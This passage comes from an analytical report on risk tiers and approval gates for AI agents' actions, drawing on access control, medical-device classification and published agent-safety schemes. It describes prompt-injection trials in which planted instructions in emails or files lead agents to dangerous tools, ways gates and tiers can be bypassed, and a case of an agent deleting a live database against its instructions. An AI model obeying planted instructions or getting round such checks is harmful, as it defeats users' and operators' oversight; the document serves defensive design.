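and a file is worth 10^*s* units. A second calculation covers the reader's need for each category, which the example below leaves out. Suppose that an organisation sets its boundaries at 10,000 and 50,000, and someone asks for a file of sensitivity 5, worth 100,000.

| Reader's clearance | Probability of disclosure | Risk | Response | Bell–LaPadula's answer |
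|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6% | 5,600 | Allow | Yes |
| 4 | 20.9% | 20,900 | Allow with safeguards | No |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 100,000 | Deny | No |

Bell–LaPadula is the special case in which the probability can only be 0 or 1. The continuous formula is also coarser than it looks. For files of sensitivity 3 or higher, the probability goes from small to nearly 1 within two steps of clearance. Cheng and colleagues say that calculated risks belong in this narrow zone, where clearance and sensitivity are close.

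The weak point is the probabilities, which Cheng and colleagues admit are guesses. They argue that every access policy is a guess about the future, and that people can at least rank requests consistently by how likely misuse is. But a correct ranking isn't enough when the system multiplies probability by value.

With the same settings, the probability never falls below 4.7%. A file of sensitivity 8 is worth 100 million units, so its risk is several million even for a reader with the highest clearance. When a reader with the lowest clearance opens a file of sensitivity 3, the risk is only about 1,000. With the boundaries above, the system would refuse the first reader and admit the second. An organisation could change the settings to avoid this, but it would need to know roughly the right values. The paper describes a working prototype and doesn't test its probabilities against real leaks.

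The proposal's most useful idea for agents may be its risk budget. Each user has a limited amount of risk, and a request in the middle band uses up the difference between its risk and the soft boundary. The reader with clearance 4 would use about 10,900 units. An agent that makes twenty mistaken payments of $100 never triggers a $500 limit on single payments, however many levels the gate has, but it would use up a budget.

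### Rating data and rating effects

These schemes mostly rate data, systems and identities in advance, whereas a gate has to rate what an action will do. A file keeps its classification whether a program reads it or deletes it, and Bell and LaPadula point out that their proof holds whatever kinds of access a system offers. Sandhu describes models in this family as mainly about confidentiality, with some use for integrity and at best a tenuous connection to availability.

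Of the five test cases, the customer records suit access-control labels best. If the file has a "customer data" label and outside addresses aren't cleared for it, the gate can stop the email without estimating how bad the leak would be, even if an attacker has hijacked the agent. These labels help little with the payments, where the harm is lost money, or with the restart, which discloses nothing.

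FIPS 199 suits a gate better, since it rates consequences and includes lost availability. But its three ratings describe the worst case for a whole system. An agent can read a log and delete a database on the same system, and a gate using only those ratings would have to treat both actions alike. The ratings are more useful as one input among several. In the PocketOS case, a label marking the database as live could have helped a gate detect that an agent working in staging was about to delete something outside staging. Regulators who classify medical devices and developers who sort agents' actions into tiers have to judge effects more directly.

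Clearances don't carry over well to agents either. They rest on background checks and on how likely a person is to give in to temptation, whereas an agent that cancels the wrong job has usually misunderstood what the user wanted. Sandhu describes an old practice that does carry over. A user with a Top Secret clearance can log in at the Secret level, and the programs they run then get only Secret access. An agent can likewise work with less access than its user has, which might have kept the PocketOS agent inside its staging environment.

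## Risk classes for medical devices

Medical-device regulators judge what a product could do to a patient, which is closer to an agent gate's job than labelling files is. The United States sorts all devices, from bandages to heart valves, into only three classes, and the European Union uses four.

### Classes defined by the controls they need

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each device to a class by the level of control needed for reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective (FDA, *Regulatory Controls*), rather than starting from a scale of harm.

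| US class | What the maker must meet | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | General controls, such as rules on labelling and reporting faults | Elastic bandage |
| II | General controls plus special controls, such as a performance standard | Infusion pump, which delivers fluids or drugs into the body |
| III | General controls plus premarket approval | Replacement heart valve |

Premarket approval is FDA's most demanding review of medical devices. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* says the maker must give the agency valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The guide gives the elastic bandage as an example of a device that normally needs no notification before sale.

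A device in a lower class can be more dangerous than one in a higher class. Market Realist's *How Does the FDA Classify Medical Devices?* (2015) lists infusion pumps in class II, while the information company Clarivate lists soft contact lenses for extended wear in class III, along with heart valves. A faulty pump can kill a patient within minutes, while contact lenses almost never kill anyone. The pump is in the lower class because regulators know which standards and tests make it safe enough.

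A new type of device can also change class while its hazards stay the same. According to FDA training slides, a novel device with no existing classification would fall into class III. Its maker can use the De Novo process to move it to class I or II by showing that general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough. Makers of later devices of the same type can then use it as a precedent.

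The designer of a gate could likewise start from the available responses. Some actions need only a log entry, some need a particular safeguard, and others need a person's approval. The $1,000 payment with an hour to recall it could run if the gate notified the user at once, since the notice and the recall window together make a special control. The payment with no recall would need approval first. The PocketOS deletion would have changed class when Railway extended its 48-hour delay to agents' commands, although losing the database would be just as bad.

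This method creates a separate class only where the response differs, so no level is redundant. But it depends on knowing that the safeguard works. If the user doesn't read notices, the recall window is worth very little, and the class doesn't show how large the loss would then be.

### Europe's four classes

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers classify their own devices, using 22 rules and each device's intended purpose. Under those rules, a dressing that only acts as a barrier over a wound is class I, a device for recording X-ray images is IIa, a blood bag is IIb and a breast implant is III.

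A device's class mainly determines how much outside scrutiny it receives. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices* explains that every device in class IIa or above needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Most class I devices don't, although a notified body checks particular aspects of some, such as sterility. Among the higher classes, the notified body reviews the technical documentation of every class III device, but only a sample for class IIa and most of class IIb. The largest increase in scrutiny is therefore between classes I and IIa, so manufacturers have the most to gain from keeping a device in class I.

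Many of the rules use facts that a manufacturer can establish without estimating harm. A simple device placed in a natural opening of the body is generally class I if it stays there for under an hour, IIa for up to 30 days and IIb for longer. A device in direct contact with the heart is usually class III. A gate could use similar facts, such as the number of recipients of an email, whether any of them are outside the company, or how long a payment can be recalled. A program can look these up in milliseconds without having to judge whether a loss is "serious".

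If several rules apply to a device, the strictest one wins, much like the high-water mark in access control.

### Rule 11 and irreversible harm

Rule 11 grades software mainly by the decisions it informs. Diagnostic software doesn't touch the body, so its class can't depend on where in the body it is used or how long it stays there.

| What the software is for | EU class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions on diagnosis or treatment that may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
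| Informing decisions that may cause a serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Informing other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Monitoring other bodily processes | IIa |
| Anything else | I |

A program that identifies strokes on brain scans would be class III, since a wrong answer could lead to a patient's death. One that helps a doctor choose a cream for mild eczema would probably be class IIa.

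Rule 11 treats any irreversible deterioration, however small, as equivalent to death. Read literally, it puts software in class III if an error might leave a patient with very slight permanent hearing loss, but in class IIb if an error might put the patient in intensive care for a month, followed by a full recovery. A gate that stops every irreversible action has the same flaw in the case of the scratch file. The people drafting EU guidance on the rule seem to have noticed the problem. *MDR Rule 11 Software*, from the German consultancy Johner Institute, notes that a draft of the guidance added the word "serious" after "irreversible". That addition makes the classification depend on the magnitude of the harm as well as its permanence, but the regulation as adopted doesn't contain it.

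A second dispute concerns probability. COCIR (2017), a European trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, called the rule "fundamentally flawed", partly because it accounts for the severity of a harm but not its probability. A class might therefore be a poor guide to risk. COCIR's members would benefit from lower classes, but its description of the rule is right, since "may cause" covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Ignoring probability is less of a problem for a severity signal in a gate if the gate gets evidence about probability from another source.

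Lawyers and consultants also disagree about whether any medical software belongs in class I, the lowest class. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says virtually none does under the current wording, while another article from the Johner Institute argues that some does. If Gleiss Lutz is right, software effectively has only three risk classes, and nearly every maker of a simple health app needs a notified body.

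The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (16 December 2025) would change the rule as part of amending the whole regulation. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for certain devices, including software, which would free some of them from notified-body assessment. In *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, Solicitors Journal calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to remain in class IIa or above.

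The proposal can't become law until both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree to it (European Parliament, 2025). The Parliament's public health committee has approved revisions that largely keep the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

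### Nine cells and four categories

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, had already proposed a different way to grade software. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers programs that work independently of any medical hardware and places each on a grid with two scales.

One scale measures how serious the patient's situation is. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A serious situation is usually less urgent, but a wrong diagnosis could still lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lasting harm. In a non-serious situation, the disease progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment.

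The other scale measures how much the program's output matters to the decision. The output may directly treat or diagnose the patient, guide the next test or treatment, or only inform a clinician about the options.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

If each scale runs from 1 to 3, the nine cells follow a simple formula:

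category = situation + significance − 2, with a minimum of 1

A step down on one scale cancels a step up on the other. If the higher of the two ratings set the category instead, any program for critical patients would be in the top category, even one that only stores background information.

Adding would also help with the five test cases. With the earlier rough ratings for difficulty of undoing and magnitude, the same formula gives 4 for the leak of customer records, 3 for the payment with no recall, 2 for the server restart, 2 for the scratch file and 1 for the payment that the user can recall. The scratch file is now well below the leak, but it still ties with the server restart, which interrupts 40 people's work. The formula counts one step of permanence as equal to one step of magnitude, and nothing in the arithmetic justifies weighting them equally.

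### Classifying a skin-cancer program

One of IMDRF's examples is a program that analyses the shape of a skin lesion and its surroundings to identify whether the lesion is malignant. Its maker would classify it as follows:

1. **Purpose.** The program itself gives the diagnosis, so it belongs in the "treats or diagnoses" column.
2. **Situation.** Skin cancer can be life-threatening, may need major treatment and may be urgent, so the situation is critical.
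3. **Category.** The cell where they meet is category IV.
4. **Other uses.** If the maker also sold the program for less dangerous conditions, it would stay in category IV, because the highest category applies.

IMDRF puts a similar program in category III. This program photographs lesions and tracks their growth, and a clinician combines its output with other evidence to make the diagnosis. The disease is equally dangerous, but a clinician with other information can catch the second program's mistakes. Rule 11 has no separate scale for how much the diagnosis depends on the program, so a literal reading could put both programs in class III. The European Commission's guidance on classifying software includes an annex on using the IMDRF framework with the EU rules.

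Some of IMDRF's other examples are harder to defend. A program that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus (ringing in the ears) is category III because it treats the patient directly. A program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes is only category II, because it "aids" treatment of a condition that isn't normally urgent. Yet a large insulin overdose can kill within hours, while a mistake in the tinnitus program would probably do little harm. The category depends on the disease and the role of the output, not on the harm a wrong output would do. The tinnitus rating is doubtful even by IMDRF's own definitions. The example describes a condition for which minor treatment is useful, and this fits the non-serious row better, which would put the program in category II.

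IMDRF's risk categories don't by themselves imply any regulatory controls, according to an appendix to the final September document. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014), a presentation of the March draft, was about risk categories and "corresponding controls", but the final title had "considerations" in place of "controls". Each country still has to decide what to require of a category III program beyond the requirements for category II.

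### Fifteen features in place of two

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (January 2025) supplements the 2014 grid without replacing it, and also covers software inside medical hardware. It lists 15 features that can affect risk, in four groups: the medical problem, the context of use, how the software works and how it changes over time. IMDRF doesn't combine these features into a new category. It doubts that completely rigid categories are always possible or useful, because the features interact and some matter more than others.

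One of the features is the degree of autonomy. An autonomous program's output affects the patient's care without human intervention. A supervised program also acts without approval, but a person can stop it. A conditionally autonomous program handles some results alone and passes others to a person. A non-autonomous program only helps a person decide.

IMDRF gives the example of a conditionally autonomous program that searches health records for people with prediabetes. A clinician reviews everyone whose risk is above a threshold but isn't told about anyone below it, so the clinician can correct false alarms but not misses. The reasoning stage in auto mode has the same limitation.

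There is no broad agreement on how to estimate the chance that software will fail, so the IMDRF document also suggests setting it to 1 and, where possible, using other factors to estimate the chance of harm. For the mistaken $1,000 payment, that means assuming the account number is wrong, then considering whether the bank would reject it or the user would notice in time. This keeps an uncertain estimate of the agent's reliability out of the severity rating, though the gate still needs one to decide how often to interrupt.

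### Safeguards outside the software

Makers of medical software also use a scale for the development work itself. IEC 62304, an international standard, sets out three software safety classes. In the version amended in 2015, developers assume that the software fails and then consider what harm could follow:

| Safety class | If the software fails |
|---|---|
| A | It can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or safeguards outside the software keep the risk acceptable |
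| B | The risk is unacceptable despite outside safeguards, but the possible injury isn't serious |
| C | The risk is unacceptable despite outside safeguards, and death or serious injury is possible |

Developers of class A software still write down its requirements and test the finished system. For class B they also document its architecture and check individual components, and for class C they add a detailed design of each component. Until they assign a class, they must treat the software as class C.

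Suppose software sets the flow rate of an infusion pump. If a software failure could cause the pump to deliver a fatal dose, the software is class C. The manufacturer then adds a separate mechanical valve that limits the flow. If the worst remaining outcome is a mild overdose that still counts as an unacceptable risk, the software drops to class B. If the valve makes the remaining risk acceptable, the software drops to class A. The 2006 version of the standard counted only hardware safeguards, but the 2015 amendment also counts procedures that medical staff follow and independent software.

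A safety check inside the same software doesn't lower the class, because the assumed failure could disable the check too. The PocketOS agent's instruction not to run destructive commands was this kind of check. Railway's 48-hour delay was outside the agent, so it could have justified a lower severity rating, but only for deletions from the dashboard.

Unlike IEC 62304, IMDRF recommends categorising software before considering any safeguards. Both methods are useful to the designer of a gate. A rating that ignores safeguards shows how much depends on them, and so which ones need regular testing. The response to a particular action should depend on the safeguards working at that moment, or the gate will hold up payments that the user could easily recall.

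### Rating a device once and an action every time

A manufacturer classifies a device before selling it, and has experts and months to justify the classification. The class depends on the device's intended purpose, but many of an agent's tools have no single purpose. Classifying a command-line tool by its most dangerous use would put every command in the strictest class, the same problem as with FIPS 199's worst-case ratings.

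Classifying actions in advance works better when the categories are narrower. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* describes about 1,700 generic types of device, each assigned to a class. The people who build an agent's tools could likewise assign a starting class to "send an email" or "delete a database", and the gate could adjust it for the recipients or the environment. New tools could start in the strictest class, as novel devices do in the United States. That would be tolerable if somebody reviewed new tools promptly, but agents that write their own scripts would produce new kinds of action faster than anyone could review them.

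Mistakes in a device class are also slow to correct. COCIR objected to Rule 11 in 2017, and the institutions are still working on a revision more than nine years later. A gate's operator can change a rule within days, but no notified body checks the change. A rule that lets through more dangerous actions may therefore stay in place unnoticed until one of them does damage.

Automated defibrillators show how a device class and a gate could work together. EU rules put them in class III, together with other devices that both diagnose and treat, and that class governs the scrutiny they get before sale. During a cardiac arrest, the machine analyses the patient's heart rhythm and determines within seconds whether to give a shock. The class is no help in that yes/no decision. For an agent, the equivalent of the device class would determine which tools it gets and how much testing they undergo, while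 the gate would still have to judge each call from its arguments and the current state of the system.

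## Risk tiers for AI agents' actions

Developers who sort agents' actions into tiers assign each tool call a level and a matching response, as device regulators do for each product. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, argues that requiring a person to approve every action greatly slows routine work, while requiring no approval can let a serious mistake go uncaught. It recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but with a notification to an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval.

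A binary flag can't provide the middle tier. For the $1,000 payment that the user can take back, a yes/no gate must either interrupt someone or let the payment go through unnoticed.

Tiers can also apply one scale to different kinds of action. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, accepts that a yes/no decision is adequate for simple gating, but argues that the required level of assurance should rise with the risk. For a login, the levels might range from a password to several kinds of proof. For a task, the agent might act alone at the lowest level, draft something for a person to confirm at the next, and wait for authorization at the highest. An auditor could then see which level each action required and whether the agent met it. The document is one person's draft, submitted to the organisation that develops internet standards but not adopted by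 it. It allows systems with only two levels, but requires that programs reading the records not assume there are only two.

Because tiers have an order, a system can also tighten its limits one step at a time. Zagarella proposes raising the required level by one as soon as a check fails, and lowering it only after a run of successes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for tools in *SAFEHARNESS*, with five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When the system detects an attack, the agent loses the highest tier it still has. After five safe steps in a row, it regains one tier.

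This works only if the agent loses its tools in an order that suits the threat. After one detected attack, the agent loses its destructive tools but keeps its network tools, so it could presumably still email 3,000 customers' records to a stranger even though it couldn't delete a scratch file. If the attacker wants data, the agent should lose its network tools first.

### Published schemes compared

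Three papers use risk tiers inside an algorithm. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses them to decide which tools an agent can see. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to rank the tools that a search offers an agent. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses them to help decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one.

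| Scheme | Levels | Criteria | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Autonomous, notify, approve | Impact and reversibility | Run; run and tell an operator; wait for approval |
| Iyer and Babu | Low, Medium, High, with penalties of 0, 1 and 4 | Reversibility, visibility to outsiders, transfer of value | Show Low tools when the task needs them; hide the others until the agent has authorization |
| Younesi | R0 to R3 | Reversibility and blast radius | From R2 up, require more confidence before the small model acts alone |
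| Li and colleagues | L1 to L5 | Scope of impact, reversibility, sensitivity of data | Rank riskier tools lower; optionally allow only one tool rated L3 or above in a list of five |
| Lin and colleagues | Read-only, write, execute, network, destructive | Kind of operation | Remove tiers from the top as attacks occur |

Only the first and last schemes give every level its own response. Iyer and Babu's gate treats Medium and High alike, Younesi's rule becomes stricter at R2, and the optional filter from Li and colleagues checks only for L3 and above. In these three cases the tiers work as a binary flag, although the finer levels still feed into a score elsewhere.

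The criteria look similar but sort the test cases differently. AWS's approval tier covers anything irreversible, so it includes both the overwritten scratch file and the leak of customer records. The high-water mark has the same fault. Iyer and Babu rate any transfer of money High, even if the payment can be recalled within an hour. Younesi's examples put an email to an outsider in R2 and the deletion of a recurring calendar event in R3, so the leak would rank below a calendar mistake unless the gate considers the email's contents.

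### What the tiers do in the algorithms

Iyer and Babu's starting point is that an agent can't misuse a tool it can't see. Each tool has a record of what must be true before it runs and what it makes true afterwards. A program uses these records to search for a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal, and picks the chain with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × sum of the risk penalties

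The operator sets λ according to how much risk matters. At the default of 2, a Low step adds 1 to the score, a Medium step adds 3 and a High step adds 9. One High (irreversible) step adds as much as three Medium steps, and it scores better than four, which add 12. The labels only rank the steps, and the penalties determine how many Medium steps equal a High one. Iyer and Babu call 4 the smallest whole-number High penalty that exceeds two Medium penalties, although 3 would also work. They report that 3 and 5 give the same results if λ changes to compensate.

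The gate then applies a simpler test to the next tool in the chain. It shows the agent the tool if it is rated Low, but hides a Medium or High tool until a trusted step has recorded the necessary authorization, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. If this leaves the agent with no tools, the gate shows it the least risky one that can obtain the missing authorization.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 240 attack trials, a planted instruction in an email or file told the agent to use a dangerous tool. The simulated agent obeyed whenever it could see that tool, so every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible. Using the method's search without its risk labels or authorization cut the success rate to 25%, and the full method cut it to zero. All three setups completed every ordinary task. Tests with seven commercial and open models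 gave the same rates of 25% and zero.

Those figures largely follow from the design. A quarter of the attack tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and no agent can call a tool that the system withholds. When the attacker could forge the authorization, the success rate went back to 25%.

Varying λ shows the separate effects of the gate and the graded penalties. Attacks failed at every value of λ, so the yes/no gate was enough to stop them. The penalties affected whether the agent finished its tasks. With λ at 0.5 or below, the search kept choosing short routes through tools that the gate was hiding, and the agent completed only 89% of tasks. With λ at 1 or above, it completed them all. Iyer and Babu didn't test whether three labels do better than two, which they could have done by merging Medium and High.

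Younesi combines risk tiers with an estimate of the probability of error. A small model on the user's device proposes a call, and a gate estimates the probability that the call is wrong. If the estimate is low, the call runs. A middling estimate triggers another local check, and a high one sends the step to a larger model. The cut-offs are lower for actions rated R2 or above, so a lower estimate is enough to trigger a check. The gate can thus account for severity while keeping it separate from the probability of error.

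On 52 single-step test tasks, the gate handed 31% of steps to the large model, and the system completed 83% of tasks. Alone, the small model completed 67% and the large one 92%. Younesi then removed the features that describe risk, including the tier. This version completed two more tasks, or 86.5%, but it also handed over two more steps, so the extra help could explain the whole gain.

With the number of handovers held equal, both versions completed 82.7% of tasks. The version without risk features carried out three wrong actions rated R2 or above, and the full version carried out two. Younesi rightly treats this difference as inconclusive. The test set also had no actions in the top tier, R3. In a separate test of 100 longer tasks, the gate raised the success rate from the small model's 48% to 69%, but Younesi reports no results for that test without the tiers.

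The retrieval study gives a clearer result. An agent may have access to thousands of tools, so a search first picks the few that best match the request. Li and colleagues subtract a predicted risk from each tool's relevance:

score = relevance − λ × predicted risk

They train the risk predictor on their five levels, converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the step from L1 to L2 counts as much as the step from L4 to L5. In Iyer and Babu's penalties, the upper step is three times as large as the lower one. Neither paper derives its spacing from measured losses.

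The search returned a list of five tools for each of 1,000 requests. The table shows how often risky tools (those rated L3 or above) appeared in these lists.

| Ranking method | Places taken by risky tools | Requests needing a risky tool where the list contained one |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 18.8% | 66% |
| Relevance and predicted risk | 13.8% | 51% |
| Both, plus smoothing across related tools and the strict filter | 7.3% | 40% |

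Adding the risk predictor removed about a quarter of the risky tools with almost no loss in the overall quality of the ranking. But when a request needed a risky tool, as a request to delete a file would, the search became less likely to offer one. The study measured only which tools the agent would see and ran none of them, so it can't show how much harm the change would prevent. It also doesn't compare five levels with two.

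### Rating the call, not the tool

Li and colleagues rate each tool from its name and description because there is no call yet at the search stage. A gate, by contrast, receives the whole call, including its arguments. Younesi argues that the tier should depend on both the tool and its arguments, and gives bulk deletion with and without a filter as an example.

A tool that deletes emails in bulk might remove a dozen unwanted messages if it is filtered to one shop's old newsletters, but with no filter it empties the mailbox. A risk label based on the tool's name has to cover both cases. If the label is high, the user must approve every small cleanup, and if it is low, the tool can empty the mailbox without the user's approval.

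A filter alone isn't enough to lower the tier, since it can match every message. Younesi's list of R3 actions includes a bulk deletion with a filter. A gate could first run the filter as a search, count the matching messages and check whether deleted mail stays in a bin for a while, which would give a much better basis for the tier than the word "delete".

Iyer and Babu's annotators faced the same problem in one disagreement, over whether a tool that updates calendar events should be High because an event might be a legal deadline. The severity depends on the event, so no label on the tool can settle it. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others, which their labels don't capture.

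Tool names are becoming less informative about risk as agents write more of their own code. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate a computer by writing scripts. One call can then contain loops, conditions and many separate actions, and every call goes to the same script-running tool. An approval gate that rates calls therefore has to read the script or limit what the script can access.

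Sometimes even the arguments aren't enough, as in the PocketOS case, where reversibility depended on Railway's settings.

### Who assigns the levels

Younesi fixed the tiers in advance with a set of rules. Iyer and Babu had two people label their tools independently but don't report how often the two agreed. Li and colleagues give much more detail about their labels, which cover 6,108 tools from two libraries, UltraTool and Seal-Tools.

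Three AI systems, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen, each gave every tool a level based on its name and description. If all three agreed, Li and colleagues kept that level. If the answers spanned two neighbouring levels, they took the median, which with three votes is the majority answer. If the answers were two or more levels apart, they reviewed the tool themselves.

| | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|
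| Tools | 2,032 | 4,076 |
| All three annotators agreed | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| One level apart | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.523 | 0.856 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure for UltraTool to its more varied tools and vaguer descriptions. Across both libraries, 777 tools, or about one in eight, needed human review.

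Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right, so an expert labelled a random sample of 150 tools without seeing the existing labels. The expert chose the same level for 60% of them and came within one level for 77%. Because 62% of all the tools are in L1, someone who put every tool in L1 would be expected to match the labels slightly more often than the expert did. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.362, where 1 is perfect agreement.

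The expert's large disagreements mostly involved tools that can access personal, financial or health data but have vague descriptions. In those cases, the expert gave the higher rating. A gate built on the released labels might therefore approve too many actions that could leak data.

There is also very little evidence at the top of the scale. Only 347 of the 6,108 tools are rated L3 or above, and six are rated L5, so high overall agreement is almost no indication of whether annotators can recognise the actions that matter most.

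### Moving borderline cases up

Iyer and Babu resolve every disagreement by taking the higher label. They reason that too high a label only adds an authorization step, whereas too low a label can expose a dangerous tool.

The downside depends on how many tools are harmless. Suppose 60 of 1,000 tools are risky, and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of the tools, in either direction.

| Rule | Risky tools rated too low | Harmless tools rated too high | Share of high ratings that are correct |
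|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 6 of 60 | 94 of 940 | 36% |
| Two annotators, higher label wins | About 1 of 60 | About 179 of 940 | 25% |

The second rule prevents about five dangerous mistakes but adds 85 unnecessary high ratings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the higher tier triggers. In Iyer and Babu's system, the agent can often complete the extra authorization step by itself, such as by checking an email's details. Across the seven models, the full method used about 17% more text per task than the version without risk labels, a modest increase.

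If the higher tier requires a person's approval, the same rule creates a queue of requests. AWS advises operators to monitor the queue's length and set time limits, after which a request goes to another reviewer or the system takes a safe default action. It also recommends automatically filtering out clear policy violations before review, so that reviewers see only the ambiguous cases.

Moving doubtful tools up a level also makes the labels ambiguous, because a High label may mean that an action is dangerous or that two annotators couldn't agree. Recording the disagreement separately would let a gate request more information about uncertain cases instead of treating them as severe.

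### Three words turned into decimals

A number can make a rating look more precise than it is. Lin and colleagues' system gives each proposed call a risk score from 0 to 1. Fixed rules produce the first score, such as 0.95 for a command to delete a database. Calls below 0.3 pass this check, and the system blocks those at 0.7 or above.

For anything in between, a language model uses the call and its context to label the call "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", which the program converts to 0.15, 0.55 or 0.85. Uncertain calls go to a further check on whether the call came from the user's wishes or from an attacker's planted instructions. The program converts the first answer to 0.2 and the second to 0.9.

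The decimals contain no more information than the words. If an operator set a blocking threshold on the model's three scores, every value from 0.56 to 0.85 would block the same calls. Lowering it to 0.55 would also block every uncertain call. The distance between 0.55 and 0.85 doesn't measure anything, because a programmer chose both numbers.

The scores also measure different things. The 0.95 for deleting a database mainly reflects the severity of what the command would do, while the 0.9 for planted instructions mainly reflects authorization and the likelihood of an attack, based on who probably caused the call. A log sorted by score would place the two side by side.

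The system still reduced unsafe behaviour from 51% to 29% of scored runs in one set-up. But that result reflects all of its defences together, including filters on incoming text and the ability to restore earlier files, so it doesn't show how much the tiers or the scores contributed.

### Confirmation in Google's and OpenAI's agents

Large companies' agents use few levels. Google's *Computer Use* describes a tool that lets Gemini models operate browsers, phones and desktop computers. An internal safety system can label each proposed click or keystroke as allowed, in need of confirmation or blocked, and developers can adjust its policies by category. These labels are levels of response, so "blocked" doesn't indicate whether an action would cause large or permanent harm or merely violate policy.

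The developer's program has to enforce the decision. It should ask the user when the label requires confirmation, and stop or handle the interruption after a block. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* adds that if the user refuses, the program can send feedback to the model or end the session.

A response with no safety label counts as allowed, according to another page of Google's *Computer Use* documentation. Auto mode, by contrast, denies an action that gets no verdict. Google's choice keeps harmless steps quick, but the program can't distinguish an action the safety system approved from one it failed to check. The tool is still a preview, and Google advises against using it where serious errors can't be corrected.

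OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, describes how the company assessed risk when it designed Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by their potential harm to the user or others and by how easy the result was to reverse. Riskier actions, such as completing a purchase, needed safeguards that included explicit confirmation. The user therefore saw either a request to confirm or no request, although OpenAI had graded the risk.

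According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the company's coding agent, Codex, needs the user's consent for each app before operating it, and the user can choose "Always allow" to avoid being asked again. Codex may still ask before a sensitive or disruptive action. File edits and shell commands follow separate settings. Permission for an app is a poor guide to severity, since Codex could use the same email program to open a newsletter or to send out 3,000 customers' records. Once the user has chosen "Always allow" for that program, their chance to stop the records from being sent depends on Codex asking again.

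OpenAI's guide for developers has the simpler rule of asking for approval before making changes. In one of its examples, an agent fills in a visitor's badge, and the approval function returns yes only if the agent types the name "Mira" into the right box or clicks the button to create the badge. The function has no severity levels, but it checks the arguments, so it would stop a wrong name that a risk tier assigned to "type text" would let through.

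## Several separate yes/no flags

A severity level doesn't show whether a call is safe to repeat, however many levels the scale has. A program needs that fact to decide whether to retry when the connection drops after an agent sends a call and the agent can't tell whether it went through. Repeating a database deletion is harmless, since the user wanted the database gone anyway, but repeating a $5 payment may pay the supplier twice. Any sensible severity scale still puts the deletion higher.

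People who prefer separate flags argue that much of what matters about an action doesn't fit on a single scale. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe five properties of a tool's effects and argue that a scale from reversible to irreversible can't represent them. For example, two programs can add to a counter in either order and get the same total, but an accidental repeat makes the total wrong. Repeating a file deletion changes nothing, but the result depends on whether the deletion comes before or after someone else writes to the file.

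Like the categories in Bell and LaPadula's model, separate flags also avoid ranking unlike things against each other.

### Four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol uses flags of this kind. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that runs the agent and passes its calls to the server. Since March 2025, a server's developer has been able to attach four yes/no hints to each tool, which the Model Context Protocol schema defines as follows:

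| Hint | What "yes" means | Default | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation prompt if "yes" |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes; "no" means that it only adds things | Yes | Show a warning first if "yes" |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry after a failure if "yes" |
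| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content if "yes" |

If a developer provides no hints, the client should by default treat the tool as one that may destroy data, reach outsiders and do more harm if repeated. Leaving out the hints should therefore lead to more prompts.

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that can change something. That leaves ten meaningful combinations of hints, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest, which is more categories than any of the tiered schemes for agents has. A client can make each decision from the relevant hints alone, so it doesn't need ten policies. For instance, whether to retry a call doesn't depend on whether the tool is open-world.

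### The five actions in hints

The definitions are harder to apply than they look. Read literally, they give these answers for the five test cases:

| Action | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
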